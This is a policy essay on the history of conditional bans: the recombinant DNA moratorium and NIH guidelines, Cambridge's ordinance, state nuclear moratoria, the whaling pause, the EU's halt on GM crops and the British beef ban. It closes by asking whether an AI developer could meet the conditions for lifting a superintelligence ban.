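The first halt involved a single laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a student in the group, had already prepared the carrier DNA and shown that *E. coli* would take it up, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Robert Pollack, who taught on a summer course Mertz attended, feared the experiment might cause cancer in people. Berg postponed the work because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

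By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria, to give *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked."

On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

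- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they don't already carry, or combinations of resistance that don't exist in nature
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells.

For a third kind of experiment, joining other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975.

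The letter gives two versions of the condition for lifting the moratorium. In the first, scientists should wait until somebody has better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing the spread of the new molecules. In the second, near the end, they should wait until there have been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Good laboratory barriers could satisfy the first version even if nobody had studied the hazards. The second requires only an attempt to study them, but also requires that the questions be partly settled. Neither version names anyone to decide whether scientists have met it.

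The eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with precautions. The main principle in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment, the measures that keep altered organisms from getting out, should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

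| Estimated risk | Some of the precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from a mammal into bacteria |
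| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful drug |

The conference's best new idea was to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, which would make an accident much less serious. Nobody had bred such a strain yet, so some moderate-risk experiments were permitted but could not begin until someone did. Berg and colleagues expected suitable strains "in the near future", and the participants agreed to share them freely.

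The scientists had probably not met the letter's conditions. According to the summary statement, there was "ignorance" about the hazards, and little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. Some of the methods for preventing their spread were still only planned. The participants asked what precautions each experiment needed, which they could answer provisionally, instead of deciding whether the whole field was safe. In the terms used for the flash boiler, they replaced a class-level condition with applicant-level ones.

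Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference also kept a ban on a shorter list of experiments. They deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and any culture of more than 10 liters that could make a harmful product. The 1974 letter had also listed toxin genes, but not dangerous pathogens as a separate category. Animal virus DNA, which the letter had put off limits, could now go into weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory.

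### The guidelines of 1976

NIH turned these principles into detailed rules on June 23, 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes a system with outright prohibitions, approvals, and standing conditions for everything else. Six kinds of experiment were forbidden for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or from certain cancer viruses
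- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing an organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they don't naturally acquire, if this could make a medicine less useful
- growing more than 10 liters of an organism known to make a harmful product.

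Only the last item came with an exception. NIH's advisory committee could allow a larger batch if it would directly benefit society.

Every permitted experiment needed both a physical and a biological level of containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. The biological levels applied to K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 used the normal strain. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to have confirmed this.

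One in 100 million is a strict standard, but bacteria are numerous. If a technician spilled a flask containing 10 billion of them, the expected number of survivors would be up to

10^10 × 10^−8 = 100,

so it made sense to require physical barriers as well.

| Source of the DNA going into *E. coli* K-12 | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
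| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

These levels apply to a mixture of fragments from the whole animal, where nobody knows what each fragment does. A scientist who had purified a single piece of bird DNA to 99%, and could show that it carried no harmful genes, could drop one level on either scale. An individual researcher could meet this condition with evidence.

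NIH had to examine the data and certify each EK2 or EK3 strain. Once one laboratory had done the work to get a strain certified, everyone could use it. By January 1977 NIH had certified one weakened strain for use with either of two plasmids, and one bacterial virus that could carry DNA. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain, so work with primate DNA could be done only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

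In their grant applications, researchers also had to estimate the hazards of their work. Their university certified that it had the right facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the estimate. Anyone who wanted to change a project already under way had to get NIH's approval again, which annoyed many people.

Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time. Singer thought they were similar in strictness, but they didn't forbid any experiment outright. Regulators could therefore respond to the worry about recombinant DNA without a list of banned experiments.

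The American rules applied to scientists with NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but they weren't law, so companies followed them only if they chose to. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, by Talbot's count. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that the proposals ranged from licenses for researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until somebody had assessed the risks. None reached the floor of either chamber.

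### Thirty months without a change

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, later wrote that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The guidelines had no procedure for revision. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science kept expanding.

NIH published a draft revision of its guidelines in September 1977 and held a hearing that December. It published another draft in July 1978, held another hearing and received 170 letters. Meanwhile, the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. NIH issued the new guidelines in December 1978.

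They lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted some that NIH now considered harmless. They also let the NIH director approve exceptions to the prohibitions, after public notice and advice from the committee, so scientists could now make a case for doing prohibited work.

Perhaps the most useful change was a procedure for revising the guidelines. Anybody could propose a revision. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and an official then decided. The first revision had taken 30 months, but after that NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

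| Date | Forbidden | Rules for other work |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Advice to think carefully about animal DNA |
| February 1975 | Dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, large harmful batches | Four levels of containment |
| June 1976 | Six kinds of experiment | Physical and biological levels, with NIH review |
| December 1978 | Much the same list, but the NIH director can grant exceptions | Lower levels and the first exemptions |
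| July 1981 | As in 1978 | NIH exempts work with *E. coli* K-12 |
| April 1982 | Nothing outright | The riskiest experiments need prior review |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to Johnson, so the 1981 exemption covered up to that share of the field. Putting DNA from an animal virus into K-12 had been off limits in 1974 and had required a P4 laboratory in 1976. By the summer of 1981, a scientist could do it with most such viruses without following any federal rules on recombinant DNA. In seven years the experiment had moved from prohibition to exemption, the two ends of Biber and Ruhl's spectrum.

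In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected that change. The advisory committee then drafted a version that dropped the prohibitions and only warned against work with toxin genes and drug resistance. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required prior review of certain experiments. The committee chose Gottesman's version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3.

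Some of those experiments still need permission. Two decades later, NIH (2002) required approval from both NIH and a local committee for some experiments, including work with the genes for potent toxins.

### What the experiments found

Part of the evidence was about K-12 itself, which had lived in laboratories for so long that it did badly anywhere else. It doesn't usually settle in a healthy gut. Singer also mentions a test of lambda, a bacterial virus that scientists used for carrying DNA into K-12. Someone swallowed 100 billion lambda particles, and none turned up in the feces. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA can't make it cause disease.

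A direct test was more convincing than that expert judgment. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but apparently doesn't infect people. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice caught polyoma. When the team injected mice with certain forms of the recombinant DNA without the bacteria, some did become infected, though far less readily than with the virus itself.

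Scientists deliberately gave bacteria the genes for an infectious virus and then gave the bacteria to animals that could catch the virus, but the bacteria didn't pass on the disease. The experiment involved only one virus and one kind of animal, but it was a demanding test of the fear behind the 1974 letter.

It was also an experiment that the letter had asked everybody to defer, because it joined the DNA of an animal virus to a plasmid. If the halt had lasted until somebody measured the hazard, nobody who obeyed it could have used this experiment to do so. The 1976 guidelines let the team do it under strict containment, but an opponent sued in May 1977 to block the study, and a court didn't rule for NIH until March 1978. The results appeared in 1979, too late to have influenced Asilomar or most of the 1978 revision, but in time for the exemption of K-12. Dean Ball objects to a ban on superintelligence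 on the grounds that somebody has to build much of the dangerous thing to study it, and that objection applied literally here.

By 1983, Talbot writes, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant bacterial lines, called clones, without any demonstrated hazard. Suppose each clone had the same small chance p of causing noticeable harm. The chance of seeing no harm from a million clones would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million. This record of no demonstrated hazard therefore makes a larger risk per clone unlikely.

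But that calculation applies only to the kinds of clone people had made. It is weak evidence about botulinum toxin or smallpox, because the guidelines had kept scientists from cloning those genes. It made sense to exempt K-12 and still require a review for toxin genes.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for P3 work, and some of its biologists objected. The Cambridge city council held a hearing on June 23, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that anything might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Cambridge Day (2026).

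On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. Talbot notes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They met twice a week for about four months and heard more than 75 hours of testimony, with advocates for each side arguing as if before a jury.

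The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council, which had split 5–4 over the moratorium, adopted the recommendation 9–0 on February 7, 1977.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than NIH could by making the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. A city committee had to review every research proposal. The ordinance also banned any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2, so a Harvard scientist could not put mixed DNA from an adult monkey into *E. coli* in Cambridge. If NIH later relaxed the containment for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change.

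In November 1980 the council voted to revive the review board because companies wanted to use recombinant DNA in manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). By 1993 anyone who wanted to work with recombinant DNA needed a city permit, which had to be renewed every year. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), the city can revoke or refuse to renew a permit only after notice, a hearing and a finding that the holder materially broke the rules. It can close a laboratory immediately if there is a severe threat to public health, but must hold a hearing afterward. The city still forbids work that needs the highest level of containment, now called BL4.

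Cambridge went from a moratorium to a permit system that protected permit holders. The council had little new evidence about the hazards when it voted, since the mouse experiment was still two years away. But in those months it had gained a set of rules that Cambridge residents had examined and accepted. The Cambridge board is a small example of how a government might establish the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, although seven people can represent a city more easily than a country.

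About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the rules helped attract companies such as Biogen, which opened there in 1983. Lipson's position may incline him to favor the rules, and companies may also have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But the permit requirement clearly didn't drive the industry away.

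### The draft of August 2026

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, contains a draft policy that would cover toxins, prions and natural germs that cause human disease, as well as genetically modified cells and organisms, except plants. It would apply, for instance, to a laboratory growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria.

The draft would loosen the rules for low-risk work. A local committee now needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), local committees could do this themselves for moderately dangerous agents, while NIH would still decide the first request for each of the more dangerous ones. A single committee member could approve some routine experiments for the whole committee, which the current guidelines don't permit. In return, each institution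 would have to give a written assurance that it will follow the policy, get NIH to approve that assurance every four years, and publish its accident reports.

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, which it had apparently not done by early December. Until then, the existing guidelines apply, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft is separate from the 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

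The change could raise a small legal question in Cambridge. Under the city's 1993 ordinance, NIH's amendments to its guidelines take effect locally unless the health commissioner acts on them within 60 days. But if NIH abolishes the guidelines, the old ones stay in force in the city. A lawyer could argue either that the new policy amends the guidelines or that it abolishes them, and the answer might matter to a company working on modified plants.

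### Why the 1974 halt was easy to end

The scientists who declared the 1974 halt wanted to do the experiments themselves. Every month of waiting delayed their own research, and they could resume it without anyone's permission. A legislator who has voted for a ban usually loses much less by leaving it in place. This made the halt unlikely to drag on, but it also meant that scientists were deciding whether their own research should resume.

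The voluntary agreements made at Asilomar might not have held for much longer. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 they "were losing their hold on the scientists". An environmental impact statement could have taken years, so he issued the guidelines without waiting for one.

The hazard was also easy to study on a small scale. If the polyoma test had gone badly, some mice in a sealed laboratory would have caught a mouse virus. There may be no similarly safe test for a technology whose first failure could be a disaster, as Max Tegmark believes is true of superintelligence.

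Few groups had the technique in 1974, and many of the leading ones signed the letter. Time's account of the requests for plasmids suggests that more groups were about to acquire it. But newcomers needed materials from the pioneers, and most also needed money from NIH, which funded the vast majority of the work. By the time thousands of laboratories were involved, the halt was long over and NIH only had to enforce conditions on its grants.

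Recombinant DNA was already attracting commercial interest during the halt. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Still, companies had little influence on the 1974 letter or on Asilomar. By July 1981, when NIH exempted K-12, the Supreme Court had ruled that inventors could patent living organisms, and investors were putting a lot of money into the field.

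Some critics think politics did more than evidence to relax the rules. The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists promoted a reassuring view of the risks partly to escape regulation by Congress. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by NIH and EMBO, a European organization of molecular biologists, to loosen the American guidelines. It also reports that the 1978 revision suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. That was a large change from 1976, when containment levels started high and scientists needed substantial evidence to lower them.

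The critics are right that no experiment could settle who should bear the burden of proof. Fredrickson himself describes how scientists and their organizations appealed to Congress against the 1977 bills, and how legislators then lost interest. But politics also kept the rules strict, through lawsuits, hearings and two and a half years without a revision. And K-12 did turn out to be a poor carrier of disease, so the case for exempting it would have been good even without lobbying.

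Others, including Sheila Jasanoff and fellow scholars of science and society, have argued that Asilomar was too narrow because the scientists reduced a public question to a technical one about accidents. The summary statement supports this. It discusses accidental harm to workers, the public and other species, but not biological weapons, changing human genes, or who would own the results. In June 1982, NIH's committee considered prohibiting the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, but decided that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered it.

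Leaving people out also made the early rules worse at matching precautions to risk. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists hadn't consulted more experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. With their advice, the first guidelines might have been less strict.

The Cambridge board brought in outsiders, but the council had asked it about public health, not money. Money came up when the companies arrived. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that in 1981 councilor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Under the 1993 ordinance, permit holders pay for the committee's staff.

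## Whether conditional bans end when their conditions are met

The biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 allowed most of them to resume about seven months later. California banned new nuclear plants in 1976 until the federal government had a permanent solution for nuclear waste, and the ban is still in place. Penn reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026) that the government still hasn't found a permanent place for the spent fuel.

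### California's condition

California's *Section 25524.2*, as copied on LegalFix, bars new fission plants from using land or receiving a state certificate until the California Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that a federal agency has approved it. The commission must also report its finding to the legislature, where either house can reject it within 100 legislative days.

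This condition is a little easier to meet than most news reports suggest. The section requires a proven and approved disposal method, but a disposal site doesn't have to be available when the commission makes its finding. In theory, the ban could end before anyone buried any fuel. But the commission found no such method in 1978 and has not found one since.

A companion section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, requires the commission to keep receiving and processing applications, but it can't grant a certificate until the state's conditions are met. A utility can therefore still apply, as it would under a license, but no evidence about its own reactor can get it a certificate.

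Only the federal government could approve a disposal method, and it had little reason to hurry for California's sake. According to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, Congress passed a nuclear waste law in 1982 and in 1987 ordered a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government chose that site in 2002, but Nevada kept objecting, and Congress withdrew the money in 2011.

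### Two permissions for one reactor

An American reactor also needs a federal license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two California utilities argued that this federal system prohibited a state ban, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983).

The court reasoned that Congress had put federal regulators in sole charge of radiation safety but had left states their traditional power to decide whether they need a power plant and whether it is worth the money. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its used fuel might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for an idle plant. The court accepted this as an economic reason. A state ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid, but the justices declined to investigate the California legislators' actual motives.

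The utilities also pointed out that the NRC had decided to keep licensing reactors while the waste problem was unsolved. The court answered that the NRC had found only that doing so was safe, not that building a reactor made economic sense. A company could therefore hold a valid federal license and still be unable to build in California.

California had a second rule about waste, which required the state to determine, plant by plant, that there would be enough temporary storage for the used fuel. A utility could meet this condition by building storage, whereas no utility could meet the first rule's condition, which applied to plants as a class. The court didn't rule on the storage requirement because nobody yet knew how the state would apply it.

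### How other states ended their bans

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have banned nuclear plants in some form since the 1970s. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts 14, probably because it leaves out Connecticut and New York, which now allow some construction. Six states have fully repealed their bans since 2016, and Connecticut has partly lifted its own.

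| State | Condition in the old law | How the ban ended | Had anyone met the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Room at a disposal site for all the state's high-level waste, and a benefit to electricity customers | Repealed, 2016 | No disposal site existed |
| Kentucky | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Repealed, 2017 | No |
| Montana | Approval of the plant by the state's voters | Repealed, 2021 | No |
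| West Virginia | A working national disposal site, and proof that the plant made economic sense | Repealed, 2022 | No disposal site existed |
| Connecticut | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Exception for one existing site, 2022; towns may opt in to advanced reactors, 2025 | No |
| Illinois | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Repealed for reactors of up to 300 megawatts, 2023, and for larger ones, 2026 | No |
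| New Jersey | A disposal method approved by the NRC | Replaced with a test of safe storage, 2026 | No |

The Illinois legislature passed the second repeal in 2025, so some lists give that year as its date. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on January 8, 2026, and Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) gives June 1 as the date it would take effect.

The seven rows in the table are not independent tests, because every ban except Montana's depended on the same federal failure to dispose of waste. If Yucca Mountain had opened in 2010, several of the bans might have ended on their own terms within a few years of each other.

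New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a law on April 8, 2026, that changed the state's condition for approving nuclear plants. The state's announcement called the old condition "an outdated standard that cannot be met". The state's environmental commissioner may now approve a plant if it will store its waste safely and in line with Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. A company can meet this condition for its own plant, so the law has in effect turned a conditional ban into a licensing requirement.

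Politicians who wanted repeal mostly talked about electricity. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes governors trying to keep up with demand from data centers while still meeting their climate goals. The share of Democrats who favored nuclear energy also rose, from 34% in 2016 to 46% in 2025, according to Gallup polls.

New Jersey did give one reason that addressed the original worry about waste. It said that storing used fuel at power plants has a perfect safety record in the United States. That evidence took decades to gather. But the bans required disposal, so safe storage could not satisfy the condition however long it continued, and legislators who found the record convincing had to change the law.

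The Illinois anti-nuclear group NEIS objected to repealing the state's ban on new reactors. In *The Case Against Nuclear Moratorium Repeal*, it argues that the ban gave the state leverage over the federal government and kept Illinois from becoming a dump for high-level waste. The leverage can't have been very strong, since the ban dated from 1987 and the federal government never opened a disposal site. The ban also didn't stop the state's existing reactors from adding 250 to 300 tons of waste a year to the more than 11,000 tons already there. But NEIS is right that new reactors will add to this waste and that the state has given up a reason for anyone to remove it.

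Eight states still have bans on building nuclear plants, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Hawaii requires a two-thirds vote of both legislative houses before anyone builds a plant, and Maine requires a statewide vote and a working waste disposal site. The institute also ties Minnesota's ban to waste disposal, but the U.S. Department of Energy describes it as an outright ban, which would mean only repeal can end it.

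California's ban is also still in force. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2647, which doesn't lift the ban but orders a study of whether new nuclear plants could help the state reach 100% zero-carbon electricity by 2045 (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026)). The law's sponsor, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, said it would provide the information "to make a new choice", and Penn reports that legislators now worry much less about storing fuel than about missing their energy goals. If the ban ends soon, it will probably end the way New Jersey's did.

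California's ban has worked as written, since nobody has met its condition and the ban remains. The state laws therefore can't show whether legislators would have kept a ban after somebody met its condition. They do show that a condition can stay unmet for fifty years, and that legislatures will drop it when they strongly want what the law bans.

### The pause on commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* apply the zero limits from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The commission was to keep the limits under review, using the best scientific advice, and by 1990 at the latest to assess their effects on whale stocks and "consider modification".

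In *The 'moratorium'*, the International Whaling Commission says the vote took place because scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on catch limits and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The commission adds that the wording implied it might set limits above zero for some stocks once the science improved.

The science did improve. The commission's scientists developed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from estimates of current whale numbers and records of past catches. The less certain the estimates, the lower the limit. If a stock appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling began, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the method on whale populations simulated over a hundred years, including cases in which the estimates were badly wrong.

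The commission accepted the specification for this method in 1992, as its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records. But it didn't use the method to set any catches. According to its *Annual Report 1999* (1999), more work had to come first, including rules for inspectors and observers. Governments argued about those rules for years and gave up in 2006. In 2010 the commission considered a compromise that would have created a ten-year interim period while members tried to settle their larger differences, but that failed too (International Whaling Commission, 2010).

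Supporters of whaling think the commission changed its demands after its scientists delivered the safe method it had asked for. The stated aim of the treaty that created the commission is to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. Philip Hammond, who chaired the commission's scientific committee, resigned in 1993 in protest at how the commission had treated the committee's unanimous advice.

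This complaint is stronger as a point about good faith than about the text. The commission had promised to assess and to consider, and a government can consider a proposal and then vote against it. The 1982 text, known as paragraph 10(e), sets a date for review but no condition for lifting the pause. Many people on both sides still treated it as if better science would end the pause.

The voting rule explains much of the rest. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling, along with easier voting rules, and lost by 27 votes to 41. To win it would have needed

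0.75 × 68 = 51

votes. Now suppose that the 1982 text had instead let the zero limits expire unless the commission renewed them by the same majority. The opponents of whaling would then have been the ones who needed 51 votes, and with 41 they would have lost. The same governments, voting the same way, would have ended the pause. What the law does when nobody can assemble a majority mattered more here than anything the scientists found.

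There is a good case that the pause should have stayed anyway, partly because of past cheating. After the Second World War, Soviet fleets left about 180,000 whales out of their official reports. Safe catch limits depend on accurate records, so it was reasonable to insist on independent observers before anyone used the new method. Whales also breed slowly, and a depleted stock may take many decades to recover.

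The other part is moral. A method for calculating how many whales people can kill without endangering a stock doesn't settle whether they should kill any. Someone who thinks it is wrong to harpoon an intelligent animal that may take minutes to die won't change their mind just because the animal is common. Governments with that view never agreed that science alone would decide whether whaling resumed, and the commission's account lists their attitude among the reasons for the 1982 vote. These governments could have said so more plainly in the text and proposed a permanent ban, though they might not have got three-quarters of the votes for one.

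The pause on commercial whaling has had a drawback even for people who support it. Norway formally objected to the decision, so it isn't bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Both countries now set their own catch limits and hunt without the international observers the commission had wanted.

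### Europe's halt on modified crops

No law imposed the European halt. A company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union needed approval under a 1990 directive, which stayed in force until a stricter one replaced it in 2002. Companies kept filing applications and officials kept reviewing them, but after October 1998 officials approved none under the directive until the halt ended.

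In June 1999 five governments explained what they were doing. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. At the time, EU governments had 87 weighted votes between them, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. The five had

3 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 30.

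They could therefore stop the other governments from approving a product, but only temporarily. If the governments couldn't agree within three months, the European Commission was supposed to adopt its own proposal. In practice, the Commission didn't take applications to that stage.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied having a moratorium and said that individual applications were simply taking time. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was established.

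The panel ruled that the halt, which postponed every final decision, was a choice about how to run the approval procedure. The three complaining countries had argued that it amounted to a ban on selling modified crops. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, such a ban must rest on a scientific risk assessment, and the EU had none that covered every modified crop. But the approval law already made it illegal to sell a modified crop before approval, and the halt added no new prohibition, so the EU didn't need a risk assessment to justify it.

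But the same agreement requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel read "undue" as unjustified, so whether a delay is lawful depends on the reason for it, not its length. The EU argued that its existing rules were inadequate and better ones were on the way. The panel didn't accept this as a reason to delay every final decision, since officials could still have judged each product under existing law. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined.

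The panel accepted that new scientific evidence relevant to all modified crops might justify holding back every approval while experts studied it. The panel didn't decide whether modified crops are safe, and nobody had asked it to strike down the approval system.

Six EU countries had separately banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. The panel treated those measures as prohibitions and found them unlawful because they weren't based on adequate risk assessments. A government that refuses to decide may therefore face an easier test than one that openly bans something, because it needs only a reason for the delay, whereas a ban needs scientific evidence of a risk. The rider that stops US regulators from considering embryo editing also prevents a decision, although Congress at least put it in a statute.

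The duty to decide helped the companies only a little. Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a seed company had to persuade its own government to sue. The ruling came seven years after the five governments' declaration and more than two years after the halt ended.

Five governments had said they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing them. The EU adopted those rules in September 2003, and they applied from April 2004. Approvals resumed a month later, on May 19, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweet corn called Bt11 for food. From these dates alone, the conditional ban seems to have worked as intended.

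However, most of the five still voted against Bt11, and the Commission approved it only because the governments as a group couldn't reach a decision. The WTO case was also under way by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new rules from that of US pressure. The EU has since approved many modified crops for import but hardly any for European farmers to grow.

### What three cases leave open, and British beef

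These are three prominent cases, and bans become prominent partly by lasting a long time. Nobody writes histories of the Texas burn bans that end when it rains. Even if someone had picked three bans at random and none had ended on its terms, that would establish little. If 63% of all conditional bans did end on their terms, three failures in a row would still happen with probability

(1 − 0.63)^3 ≈ 0.05,

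or about one time in twenty. So the cases can't show how often conditional bans outlast their reasons. They are more useful for showing how it happens, and for that it helps to look at a ban that did end when its condition was met.

In March 1996 the EU banned Britain from exporting beef, just after the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. The ban covered the whole country, including farms that had never had a case. That June, EU governments agreed on steps that Britain would have to take, such as killing the cattle most at risk and keeping better records of the rest. In August 1999, after its inspectors had checked the new arrangements, the EU let Britain export boneless beef from young animals with a documented history.

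Before lifting the remaining restrictions, the EU required Britain to have fewer than 200 cases a year per million adult cattle and to pass another inspection. Britain had done both by 2005, and the EU lifted them in May 2006, ten years after the ban began.

British farmers and officials could help meet this condition by killing the offspring of infected herds and keeping contaminated feed away from cattle, which would reduce the number of cases, whereas no utility in California could open a disposal site in Nevada. Vets counted the cases every year, so a government that wanted to keep the ban would have had to dispute a published figure. The British government also took part in the meetings where the decision was made, and had an angry farming industry behind it.

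The EU governments that set the condition for British beef also accepted beef production in principle. But many members of the whaling commission wanted to end whaling permanently, so an acceptable way of counting whales removed only one of their objections.

Britain had met the agreed condition for ending the EU's general ban on its beef, and the EU began to lift that ban in 1999. France, however, kept its own ban because its food safety agency still had doubts. The European Commission sued, and in December 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled that France had broken EU law. France lifted its ban in October 2002.

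## Whether an AI developer could meet the condition

Britain could get the ban on its beef lifted because farmers could reduce the number of BSE cases and vets could count them. An AI developer that wanted a ban lifted or a license granted would also need evidence that others could check. How much of it developers can produce today depends on what they have to show and whether they have to show it before or after building the system.

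### Building a system to find out whether it is safe

In the debate hosted by Shapira, Dean Ball objected that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe. A ban on building it would therefore forbid the experiments that could justify lifting the ban. A license required before training has the same problem, because there is no model yet to test.

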